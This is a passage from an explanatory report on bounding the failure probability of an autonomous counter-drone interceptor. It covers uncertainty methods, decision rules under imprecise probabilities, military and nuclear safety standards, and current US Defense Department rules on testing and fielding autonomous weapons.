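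Many of the intervals were wide. *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (2026) still uses one part of the problem as a test case. The test case's inputs include a constant that may lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and two normally distributed quantities, each with a mean between −5 and 5 and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 2.

The teams each calculated a range for the failure probability and ranked the uncertain parameters by influence. They could then each choose 4 of the 17 parameters for the organisers to narrow, and recalculate the range. Crespo reports a considerable spread in the results, and the teams disagreed about which parameters mattered most.

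Part of the spread came from how the teams ran their computations. Their inner loops had between 100 and 10,000 runs. For the outer loop, some teams sampled 500 to 5,000 settings and others used an optimiser. Teams with short inner loops missed a whole cluster of bad outcomes and so reported narrower ranges for average performance, which is why Crespo warns that smaller ranges are not better. Errors also carried over from step to step, since teams that calibrated their models differently then ranked the unknowns differently and asked for different data.

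Crespo gives three reasons why a range might be too wide to accept: the method is conservative, too little is known, or the design itself is not robust. The 2020 challenge gives some idea of how the last two interact. In it, the teams had to design a controller that met three requirements, on stability, energy use and the time the system takes to settle. Gray, Wimbush and colleagues (2021), in *From inference to design*, had 100 recordings of part of the system's behaviour, four unknown constants and five random inputs with no distributions given. To describe those distributions they needed 20 more unknowns. They later received 100 recordings of the whole system, and NASA narrowed the intervals they asked about. The range for missing at least one requirement was:

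| Design | First recordings, one interval narrowed | More recordings, three further narrowings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.70 |
| Final | 0 to 0.985 | 0 to 0.075 |

Before the new data, the final design looked hardly better than the original, because the bounds on failure probability covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 for both. The new data alone lowered the original design's upper bound by less than a third. The new data and the redesign together lowered the upper bound by a factor of 13.

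The zeros at the lower end don't rule out failure probabilities above 1%. Gray and colleagues used 200 runs for each setting, so a setting with a failure probability of 1.5% would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. They doubt that anyone can confidently claim failure probabilities below 1% from 100 recordings, whatever the sampling method.

*Model Calibration via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) kept every setting of the unknown constants that was statistically compatible with the data, then tried discarding up to a tenth of them. The results changed by less than 0.01, so in that study, at least, a few extreme settings did not cause the width of the bounds. The paper still calls its bounds overconservative as a target for choosing designs.

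### The ranges side by side

The next table compares these ranges with the earlier examples. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Case | Failure probability | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia tanks, groups A to D | $5 \times 10^{-16}$ to 0.0075 | 13 |
| Sandia tanks, probability boxes | 0 to 0.0034 | no limit |
| NASA 2020, original design, first data | 0 to 0.99 | no limit |
| NASA 2020, final design, more data | 0 to 0.075 | no limit |
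| Truss with seven random loads | 0.00025 to 0.076 | 2.5 |
| Interceptor, unknown mean only | 0.000032 to 0.00135 | 1.6 |
| Interceptor, with a discrepancy of 0.5 | 0.0000034 to 0.0062 | 3.3 |

The interceptor example has only one or two unknowns and a known distribution, so its ranges are among the narrower ones, even though they look wide. A real weapon would have dozens of unknowns, and its range would more likely start at practically zero, as in the Sandia and NASA cases.

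When the lower end is zero, the ratio of the upper end to the lower is infinite and therefore not useful. The upper end usually matters more because it limits the harm. The Sandia range was fairly informative by that measure, since its upper end was 3.4 times the requirement, whereas the first NASA range excluded almost nothing.

### Finding the unknown that causes the width

Choudhary and colleagues expect a decision-maker who faces a wide range to ask which uncertainties contribute most to it. Analysts can find out by pinching, which means calculating the range with every unknown free, then fixing one unknown at a single value and recording how much the range shrinks. They free that unknown before fixing the next. Two of the eleven teams in NASA's first challenge ranked the parameters this way.

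For the interceptor, the two unknowns are the mean margin, between 3 and 4, and the model discrepancy, up to 0.5 in either direction:

| What the engineers know | Lowest failure probability | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither value | $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,800 |
| Discrepancy is 0 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$ | 43 |
| Mean is 3 | $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 27 |
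| Mean is 3.5 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$ | 43 |
| Mean is 4 | $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 68 |

Fixing either unknown removes about half of the width in orders of magnitude, because each interval is one unit wide and the two quantities add.

The effect of pinching depends on the value analysts choose. Setting the discrepancy to zero assumes the simulator will turn out to be perfect. If live trials instead showed it was half a unit too optimistic, the upper bound would stay at $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$. A smaller ratio also doesn't always mean a lower upper bound. A mean of 3 gives the narrowest range in the table but doesn't lower the upper bound, while a mean of 4 gives a wider range and lowers the upper bound by a factor of 27.

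Real experiments narrow an interval but don't reduce it to a point. The dust-chamber experiment, which puts the mean between 3.4 and 3.6, would cut the ratio from 1,800 to 90 if the discrepancy stayed at 0.5. Enough live trials to limit the discrepancy to 0.1 would also cut the ratio to 90, even with the mean still unknown. Doing both would cut it to 4.5. Once engineers have narrowed one unknown, most of the remaining width comes from the other, so Crespo's advice to refine the unknowns one at a time and repeat the whole analysis after each makes sense.

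As the leaking pipe showed, fixing something that really varies, such as the light, would be misleading, so analysts should pinch only fixed unknowns.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis, the main alternative, gives every input a probability distribution and calculates what share of the output's variance each one explains. Choudhary and colleagues used it to screen the tank's inputs. Wall thickness explained 84% of the variance in the highest stress, and the radius explained 14%. The metal's stiffness explained 71% of the variance in the wall's largest movement but had no effect on the stress. So the quantity the testers had measured depended mostly on a property that doesn't matter for failure. The same could happen with a weapon if engineers validated the simulator on, say, detection range when the failure they feared was a wrong classification.

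### Is an experiment worth its cost?

Pinching measures what the engineers would gain from knowing a value exactly. To choose between real experiments, they also need to consider what each could find and what it would cost. Gray and colleagues did part of this for NASA's second challenge, where they could ask for only a few intervals to be narrowed. For each unknown constant they calculated the area between the edges of the output's probability box, now ($W_0$) and after halving the constant's interval from below ($W^-$) or from above ($W^+$). The score is the average shrinkage:

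$$S = 1-\frac{W^- + W^+}{2W_0}.$$

One constant scored about 28%, and the others scored 17%, 14% and 5%. The researchers asked NASA to narrow the range for the first constant, which also came first in a variance-based ranking.

The constants mattered much less for the failure probability, however. Fixing them narrowed its range only modestly, and the high failure probabilities came mainly from the unknown distributions of two random inputs. An area score doesn't reflect this because it gives every part of the box equal weight. In the interceptor example, either raising the lower limit of the mean from 3 to 3.5 or lowering the upper limit from 4 to 3.5 shrinks the area by a quarter, but only raising the lower limit reduces the highest failure probability, from $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$ to $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$.

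In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. An experiment that could not change the decision has no such value, however much it narrows the range. Suppose officials will field the interceptor only if its highest failure probability is below 1 in 500. It fails that test when both unknowns are free to vary. If an experiment found the exact mean, the interceptor would pass for any mean above about 3.38, which covers 62% of the interval, so the experiment may well be worth paying for.

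If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the same experiment would not help with this decision, because even with a mean of 4, the discrepancy would leave the upper bound at 1 in 4,300. The engineers would have to reduce the discrepancy as well, or improve the weapon.

To express this in money, analysts need a probability for each possible result of the experiment. That requires a distribution over the unknown mean, which probability boxes were meant to avoid. With only an interval for the mean, they can still check whether any possible result would change the decision.

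### Failures the simulator cannot express

A sensitivity analysis can rank only the unknowns that are in the simulator. The tank simulator did not model rounded ends or corrosion, so it could not simulate a tank failing at an end cap or rusting through, whatever its inputs. The allowance for discrepancy might cover some of these omissions, but only if they affected the tanks that the testers measured. Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that their total uncertainty is a guaranteed bound.

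The interceptor's simulator does not include temperature. According to the Wall Street Journal, heat disabled batteries and servers during an exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. A flat battery would probably ground the interceptor rather than cause a wrongful attack. A failed server could be more dangerous, for example if it supplied the positions of friendly aircraft and the interceptor kept using an old list.

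Suppose heat of that kind affects one engagement in 100, and a fifth of those end in a wrongful attack. That adds 0.002 to the failure probability, more than the width of the interceptor's original range. Ten million more simulated engagements would not reveal the increase, and neither would pinching, because the simulation has no temperature input to fix.

A bound from live trials alone covers failures that nobody thought to simulate, because every wrongful attack counts, whatever its cause. But the bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Flights on a cool range, for example, are no evidence of how a server would perform in the desert.

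## How can a fielding decision be made on a range?

The simplest way to decide is to compare both ends of the range with a requirement, the highest failure probability that officials will accept. If the upper bound meets the requirement, they accept the weapon. If the lower bound exceeds it, they reject the weapon. If the requirement lies between the two bounds, they do not have enough evidence to decide.

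With the allowance of 0.5 for model discrepancy, the interceptor's failure probability is between $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$. The interceptor meets a requirement of 1 in 100 and fails one of 1 in a million. A requirement of 1 in 1,000 lies inside the range, as it did for Sandia's storage tanks.

For a complicated weapon the lower bound will often be close to zero, so officials using this three-way rule will almost never reject the weapon. When the evidence is inconclusive, they still have to defend the site, and the weapon they already have also makes mistakes, so it helps to compare the two.

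### Rules for the undecided case

Suppose the new weapon causes between 0.003 and 6.2 wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements, and the existing one has a measured rate of 2 per 1,000. The measured rate has sampling error. If it came from 20 wrongful attacks in 10,000 engagements, its 95% confidence interval would be 1.2 to 3.1 per 1,000. The comparison below treats the measured rate as exact.

Decision theorists have proposed many rules for choosing between options when probabilities are known only to within a range. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares most of those in this table:

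| Rule | What officials do | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | drop an option if its best case is worse than another option's worst case | no decision |
| Worst case (gamma-maximin) | choose the lowest upper bound | existing weapon |
| Best case (gamma-maximax) | choose the lowest lower bound | new weapon |
| Hurwicz weighting | choose the lowest weighted average of the two bounds | depends on the weight |
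| Minimax regret | choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest | existing weapon |
| Maximality | drop an option if some other option is better under every distribution in the set | no decision |
| E-admissibility | keep each option that is best under at least one distribution in the set | no decision |

Hurwicz weighting takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. If officials put a weight $\alpha$ on the worst case, the new weapon scores

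$$6.2\,\alpha + 0.003\,(1-\alpha),$$

which equals 2 when $\alpha$ is about 0.32. Officials who give the worst case less weight than that choose the new weapon, and those who give it more keep the existing one.

Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available. If officials field the new weapon and its true rate is 6.2, their regret is 4.2 wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements. If they keep the existing weapon and the new one's true rate is 0.003, their regret is about 2. Under minimax regret, they would therefore keep the existing weapon. When one option's rate is known, as the existing weapon's is here, this rule gives the same answer as Hurwicz weighting with a weight of one half.

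The weight reflects how cautious officials want to be, so no experiment can determine it. Analysts who report an average also choose a weight, usually without saying so. If they spread their belief evenly over mean margins from 2.5 to 4.5, the new weapon's average is 1.0 wrongful attack per 1,000, which corresponds to a weight of 0.16 and favours the new weapon. If they spread it evenly over the failure probability instead, the average is 3.1, which favours the existing weapon.

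The worst-case rule usually selects a single option, even under complete ignorance, as Troffaes points out. If the new weapon's range ran from 0 to 1,000 per 1,000 engagements, the rule would still favour the existing weapon, and an official who saw only that verdict could not tell that nobody knew anything about the new one. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility instead leave several options under ignorance, and better knowledge can only shorten the list.

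The worst-case rule can also select an option that is not the best at any probability in the range. Troffaes shows this with a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet always pays 2.35, another pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, and a third pays 4 for tails and nothing for heads. The worst-case rule selects the certain 2.35 because the other two bets have lower average payoffs in their worst cases. But the third bet has a higher average payoff than 2.35 whenever the probability of heads is below 41%, and the second does whenever it is above 35%, so at least one of them is always better. The certain payment is therefore not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because no single other bet is better at every probability in the range.

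Choosing the bet on tails one time in five and the bet paying 3 or 2 the rest of the time would average 2.4 whichever way the coin fell, which is better than 2.35. A defence ministry could do the equivalent by fielding one type of weapon at a fifth of its sites and another type at the rest. Officials who compare only uniform fleets may choose a cautious weapon that such a mixed fleet would outperform.

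### Restricting the weapon

Officials can also change the options. Suppose a restricted version of the new weapon holds fire in the thickest dust, where the engineers know least about its margin, and causes between 0.01 and 1.5 wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements. Even its worst case is better than the existing weapon's 2, so it dominates that weapon, and nobody following a rule in the table would keep the existing one. The unrestricted version has a slightly better best case, but under Hurwicz weighting officials would prefer it only if they gave the worst case a weight below about 0.0015.

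This comparison counts only wrongful attacks, and a weapon that holds fire also lets hostile drones through. Suppose the site meets 1,000 hostile drones for every 1,000 other objects. The existing weapon misses 30 of them, the new one 10 and the restricted version 35. To combine the two kinds of harm, officials have to say how many missed drones are as bad as one wrongful attack. The totals below are in units of one missed drone:

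| Missed drones as bad as one wrongful attack | Existing | New | Restricted | Worst-case choice | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 10 to 29 | 35 to 40 | new | new |
| 8 | 46 | 10 to 60 | 35 to 47 | existing | new |
| 20 | 70 | 10 to 134 | 35 to 65 | restricted | restricted |

If a wrongful attack counts as less than about 4.8 missed drones, the new weapon dominates the existing one, even though its failure-probability range has not changed. If a wrongful attack counts as more than 10, the restricted version dominates the existing weapon. Between those values, neither version does, and the choice depends on the decision rule.

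The exchange rate between missed drones and wrongful attacks is a moral judgement, because a missed drone may kill people at the site and a wrongful attack may kill people in a passing aircraft. Officials who compare only failure probabilities avoid stating the rate, but their decision still implies one.

### Two weapons in one simulator

Comparing two weapons directly can be easier than bounding the failure probability of either. Interval dominance uses each weapon's range separately. Maximality uses the difference between them for every possible state of the unknowns, so an unknown that affects both weapons equally can cancel out. If $J_d$ is the gain from option $d$ and $J_e$ the gain from option $e$, then

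$$\underline E(J_d - J_e) \ \ge\ \underline E(J_d) - \overline E(J_e),$$

where $\underline E$ and $\overline E$ are the lowest and highest averages over the set of distributions. The left side is the smallest possible advantage of $d$ over $e$. The right side is what someone would calculate from the two ranges alone, and it is never larger.

For example, suppose engineers retrain the interceptor's classifier, and the simulator shows a mean margin 0.3 higher than before at every value of the dust constant. If the simulator is also equally wrong about both versions, the wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements are:

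| Mean margin of the current version | Current version | Retrained version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.072 | 3.2 |
| 4.5 | 0.0034 | 0.00079 | 4.3 |

The two versions' ranges overlap almost completely, so interval dominance does not rank one above the other. But the retrained version is safer in every row, by a factor between 2.4 and 4.3, so under maximality officials would drop the current one. They can be confident of that improvement without knowing either failure probability to within a factor of 1,000.

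A field record of the current version would help further. If that version had caused 2 wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements, its mean margin would be about 2.88. The retrained version's mean margin would then be 3.18, which gives 0.74 wrongful attacks per 1,000.

This shortcut fails when the two weapons do not share errors. A retrained neural network may respond differently to the simulator's unrealistic dust. If the two versions' discrepancies can differ by more than 0.3, the simulator cannot show which is safer. The assumption of shared errors is even weaker for weapons with different sensors, since dust affects a thermal camera and a daylight camera differently. An adversary may also have spent years learning to defeat the existing weapon and only weeks on the new one, so the weapons' relative performance could change after fielding.

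Comparing differences also takes more computation. For $n$ options, Troffaes counts $2n$ bounds under interval dominance and $n^2-n$ under maximality, or 20 and 90 for ten software versions. Each bound may need its own nested Monte Carlo calculation. Maximality excludes every option that interval dominance excludes, so analysts can apply interval dominance first and compare differences only among the remaining options.

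### When a wide range falls in one hazard band

Officials often need only a category of risk, and a wide range may be precise enough for that. The American military classifies hazards using MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to in a supplement to its safety rules issued in May. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to defence acquisition, hazards from autonomous weapon systems must go through the same safety process.

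The standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. An accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity categories, and a wrongful attack on a crewed aircraft would clearly qualify. For catastrophic accidents, the standard's example probability levels lead to these risk levels:

| Probability level | Probability of occurrence | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
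| Frequent | 0.1 or more | High |
| Probable | 0.01 to 0.1 | High |
| Occasional | 0.001 to 0.01 | High |
| Remote | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Serious |
| Improbable | below 0.000001 | Medium |

The Remote band covers a factor of 1,000 in probability. If the interceptor's mean margin could be anywhere from 3.1 to 4.7, its failure probability would range from $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $9.7 \times 10^{-4}$, a factor of about 740, but the risk would be Serious throughout. The interceptor's original range covers only a factor of 43, but it crosses the boundary at 1 in 1,000, so the risk could be either Serious or High. The classification depends on where the range lies, so narrowing the range helps only if the new range no longer crosses a boundary.

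The classification also depends on the unit of exposure. The Department of Defense allows programmes to count accidents per missile firing, per flight hour or over the life of one item, among other measures, and requires them to document their numerical definitions. If each drone has 100 engagements in its life, the range that fitted into the Remote band per engagement becomes $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ to 9% per drone, which covers three bands. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to count per engagement, because it can give a Serious rating instead of a High one.

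The standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and impossible to base on historical data. Programmes instead classify software by combining the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control the software has. Software that can cause a catastrophic accident with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene falls into the strictest class. Engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. A failure-probability range for an autonomous weapon, however narrow, would therefore be only part of the evidence.

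### How nuclear regulators decide

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long experience of making decisions from uncertain failure rates. When the owner of a nuclear plant wants to change how it operates, a probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged, and NRC staff compare the result with an acceptance guideline. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, describe how the response depends on the distance between the two:

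| Average risk | Usual response of NRC staff |
|---|---|
| At least about ten times below the guideline | check that monitoring is planned, generally no audit |
| Closer, but still clearly below | examine the findings of outside reviewers more closely, audit unlikely |
| Slightly below or slightly above | expect extra safety measures, probably audit the risk model |
| Clearly above | normally refuse, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk |

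NRC staff treat uncertain parameters much as a Bayesian would, giving each a probability distribution. The average risk determines the row of the table, even if the 95th percentile would fall in the next row. Staff also look at the percentiles when the average is close to the guideline.

They also check for unknowns that several parts of the model share, as all interceptors share one unknown mean. They call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose the interceptor has a second sensor with the same unknown failure probability as the first, and their chance failures are independent. With a flat distribution over the mean margin, the average probability that both fail is about 1.9 times the square of the average for one sensor.

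For model uncertainty, the plant's owner instead recalculates the risk under alternative assumptions, one at a time, without assigning them probabilities. If an alternative raises the result to the guideline or above it, that assumption counts as a key source of uncertainty, and the owner has to justify the change despite it.

To apply this procedure to the interceptor with a guideline of 1 in 1,000, the engineers would start from the flat average over the unknown mean, $3.8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is below the guideline. They would then suppose that the simulator puts every margin 0.5 too high. The average would rise to $1.9 \times 10^{-3}$, nearly twice the guideline, and they would have to explain why officials should accept the weapon anyway. The three-way rule gives a similar result, since 1 in 1,000 lies within the interceptor's range. However, nuclear regulators can approve a change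 whose worst case breaks the guideline if they are satisfied with the reasons.

An average failure probability well below the guideline gives some protection against the worst case, but not necessarily enough. If only the mean margin is unknown, the interceptor's highest failure probability is about 3.6 times the average, so a tenfold gap between the average and the guideline would cover it. With a discrepancy of 0.5 added, the highest is about 17 times that average, and a tenfold gap would be too small.

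When the risk is too close to the guideline, Drouin and colleagues say the plant's owner can refine the risk model, restrict the change to what the model supports, or add safety measures and monitoring. For example, if the model leaves out fires, the owner can exclude from the change any equipment that protects against fire.

In one illustration of this process, the owner of a hypothetical plant wants to keep a cooling system out of service for up to seven days at a time instead of three. The first calculation shows that the risk could exceed the guidelines. A more realistic fire analysis and extra safety measures lower the estimated risk. The owner then tests alternatives to the main modelling assumptions and identifies further safety measures where the risk under those alternatives could exceed the guidelines.

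Extra safety measures can stop only some failures. A person watching for fires can catch a slow one, but not a sudden electrical explosion. Similarly, a human supervisor with a veto over the interceptor would help if the drone follows an object for a minute before attacking, but not if it attacks within a second. Drouin and colleagues also warn that such measures are no substitute for developing a proper model.

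Monitoring suits changes whose effects nobody can predict well. The plant's owner assumes that the change will multiply the equipment's failure rate by some factor, shows that the plant could tolerate this, and then checks that the actual increase stays below the assumed one. This works only if the plant produces enough data to reveal a problem. Valves and pumps fail often enough in ordinary use to provide it, but wrongful attacks should be so rare that officials would also have to monitor the interceptor's margins.

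### Delay, selective quotation and partial answers

A range lets people quote whichever end they like, which is why some prefer a single number. From the same analysis, the interceptor's manufacturer could advertise one wrongful attack in 290,000 engagements, and a campaigner could warn of one in 160. But analysts who report a single number can pick a distribution that gives a convenient average, as the flat distributions showed. Officials can make selective quotation harder by publishing both ends together and by fixing the requirement and the decision rule before anyone calculates the range.

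A range can also become an excuse for delay, because an opponent of the weapon can always point to the upper bound and ask for another test. Meanwhile, the existing weapon causes 20 wrongful attacks in every 10,000 engagements, while the new one might cause between almost none and 62. Testers are under pressure to move faster. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* describes a "new sense of urgency" in operational testing, driven partly by the Pentagon's reform of how it buys weapons.

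But an undecided result doesn't have to mean indefinite testing, because engineers can work out which test could settle the question. The value-of-information calculation described earlier puts the upper bound on the new weapon's failure probability below the existing weapon's 2 per 1,000 if the simulated mean is above about 3.38. If the dust-chamber experiment put the mean between 3.4 and 3.6, the upper bound would fall to 1.9 per 1,000, and officials could field the weapon without further tests. If it put the mean between 3.0 and 3.2, the upper bound would stay at 6.2 per 1,000, and they would know that they had to reduce the discrepancy, restrict the weapon or improve it.

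Officials could also field the weapon in stages, for example by first allowing 1,500 engagements under close watch and stopping at the first wrongful attack. If none occurs, they can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 2 per 1,000 in those conditions. A weapon at the unfavourable end of the range would pass this trial about one time in 11,000, and on average it would make its first wrongful attack after about 160 engagements. A weapon with a mean margin of 3.5 would pass about 70% of the time, so officials would wrongly stop a good weapon in almost a third of cases.

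Stopping after the first wrongful attack limits the harm, but that attack may still kill someone. Officials could reduce the danger by starting where there are few civilians, such as over open sea. They could also have the drone choose targets without firing, then compare its choices with what the objects turned out to be. Wrong choices would then hurt nobody, and every engagement would add a measured margin.

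Evidence from limited fielding supports only limited use, because conditions differ elsewhere and an adversary may not bother to counter a weapon until it is widespread. Before officials lift a restriction, they need a new range of failure probabilities for the conditions the restriction excluded.

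## Do current rules put such a range in front of the people who decide?

The U.S. rule that comes closest to requiring that someone calculate such a range and show it to officials is Department of Defense Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). It applies when testers use simulator results in place of live data that an operational test would otherwise need.

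### What testers have to report

Under the manual, each armed service's operational test agency starts by writing an accreditation plan, which must state how much uncertainty in the simulator's results is acceptable for the intended use. Every later report on the simulator must include an estimate of its uncertainty, the assumptions behind it and the live data used to check it. Testers must deliver the results and their uncertainty in time for the decision they support. The department reasons that decision-makers cannot otherwise fully understand the risk they are accepting.

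Fixing the acceptable uncertainty early makes it harder to adjust the standard to the result, but the manual lets testers choose which quantity the limit applies to. If the plan for the interceptor accepted an error of half a unit in the simulated margin, the simulator could meet that criterion while the failure-probability range still spanned a factor of 1,800. Officials would see an uncertainty of 0.5, which sounds small, and might never see the resulting range of failure probabilities. A plan that set a limit on the highest failure probability would avoid this.

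Under the manual, testers should also collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where they have no live data, they have to discuss the simulated results in light of the simulator's limitations, and in some cases the lack of data may prevent accreditation for those conditions. Testers may extrapolate using physical laws or other well-established knowledge if they quantify the uncertainty. For the interceptor, that would probably help with the dust but not with the classifier.

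Testers who cannot compare the simulator with live data must still quantify its uncertainty, and the department accepts rough methods for this, including Fermi estimates (quick calculations from educated guesses). These are risky for rare failures, because an error of one unit in the guess for the interceptor's mean margin changes the estimated failure probability by a factor of about 43.

### Statistical and non-statistical uncertainty

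The manual divides uncertainty into two categories and asks for estimates of both. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects in a measurement, and more samples reduce it. Non-statistical uncertainty comes from "unknown but constant errors" in a measurement or simulation, and does not depend on the number of samples. These categories look like aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, but they divide things differently:

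| What is uncertain about the interceptor | Category in the manual | Usual engineering term |
|---|---|---|
| Light and clutter in the next engagement | neither | aleatory |
| The simulator's failure rate after ten million runs | statistical | epistemic |
| The mean margin after ten live trials | statistical | epistemic |
| The signal lost in dust | non-statistical | epistemic |
| The error from simulating dust as an even haze | non-statistical | epistemic |
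| How often thick dust occurs, from weather records | arguably both | epistemic |

Chance variation between engagements fits neither category. More samples measure it better but don't reduce it, and it is not a constant error. A reader who takes "statistical" to mean "aleatory" might conclude that ten million runs have dealt with chance and that only a little epistemic uncertainty remains.

The last row is ambiguous because it involves two kinds of sample, recorded days and simulated engagements. Suppose thick dust occurred on 20 of 100 recorded days. More records would narrow the estimate of how often it occurs, so the uncertainty is statistical. But the simulator uses the same estimated frequency in every run, so the error is also constant, and more simulated engagements would not reduce it. With a mean margin of 3 in thick dust and 4 otherwise, the records are compatible with failure probabilities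 from about $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $4.1 \times 10^{-4}$.

The mismatch does little harm if testers report the two estimates separately. For the interceptor, they would give a narrow interval for sampling error and a wide one for the unknown mean, which is the information officials need. However, the manual has no rule for combining the two. Measurement laboratories often take the square root of the sum of the squares, which treats a constant error as another random draw. Suppose ten live trials give an average margin of 3.5, and every measured margin may be off by the same amount, up to 0.5. If the constant error is assumed equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval, the squares method gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the failure probability. Adding the full constant error to the sampling error gives about 0.9%.

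*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, 2024) comes closer to the engineers' distinction. It covers all the models that support the department's decisions and refers to uncertainty from "inherent variability or lack of knowledge". But it lists uncertainty quantification among supplementary methods, outside the minimum that every accreditation must document. A simulator that informs a fielding decision without supplying results for an operational test must therefore be accredited for that use, but does not necessarily have to report a range.

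### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Testing must also show that the weapon is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

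The directive's glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. This is the same trade-off as between wrongful attacks and missed drones, but the directive gives neither an acceptable level nor a way to weigh one error against the other. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive relies mainly on the military safety standard it cites for numbers, and that standard's hazard bands can be a thousandfold wide.

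Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. At the fielding stage these are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they verify that:

- testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
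- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures
- lawyers have completed their review.

The officials may ask for a failure-probability range, but nothing on the list requires anyone to give them one. They could approve a weapon knowing that testers had assessed its reliability but not how uncertain the assessment was.

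These officials would probably not review the interceptor. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend a staffed site against sudden or massed attacks and target objects rather than people. Such weapons still have to go through testing, but their approval follows the ordinary acquisition rules. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

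A weapon that has passed the review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. What counts as substantial is a matter of judgement. If each retrained version of the interceptor's classifier lowered the mean margin slightly, no single change would look large, but the failure probability would climb as it did with successive countermeasures. The directive requires tests of changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to confirm that its critical safety features have not degraded. Under the directive, testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, so frequent updates would make the evidence depend more on the simulator.

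### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies. Once the new policy is out, the department has to bring all its related guidance into line, which could affect the manual too.

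The memorandum says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of reliability is performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which does not mention probability. It gave the department and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Those methods could require a range for the failure probability, but they may be classified, and the memorandum calls for publishing them only "where appropriate".

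Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the department will change its policy too quickly and start "implementing policy without actually thinking about the consequences", as he said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. He said the current policy was written to adapt to new technology.

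A department official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The software's own failure probability would matter less if a person approved every attack, but a weapon that counts as autonomous under the directive can attack without that approval.

### Fewer outside checks

Under the manual, DOT&E reviews plans for validating a simulator and independently analyses the results, but only for programmes on its oversight list. That list has become shorter. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, arguing that some of its functions were redundant or not required by law. The office can still demand a range from the programmes it oversees, but fewer programmes will have an outsider checking how testers calculated theirs.

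In July 2026, the Pentagon also withdrew DOT&E's annual reports from public view. The public had learned from those reports that the F-35's simulator still had 65 known deficiencies when officials accredited it.

### Project Agincourt and the case for speed

The department's main argument for moving faster is that delay also leads to deaths. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones, which include the interceptor. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers are to issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to "low or manageable risk". The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

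Counting delay as a risk is right in principle. In the earlier comparison, the existing weapon missed 30 of every 1,000 hostile drones and the new one missed 10. For every 1,000 hostile drones that arrive while the new weapon awaits another test, 20 more get through. Fielding it might cause up to 4.2 additional wrongful attacks per 1,000 other objects, or prevent about two. Officials need both figures to compare the risks, and "low or manageable risk" does not specify which end of the range to use.

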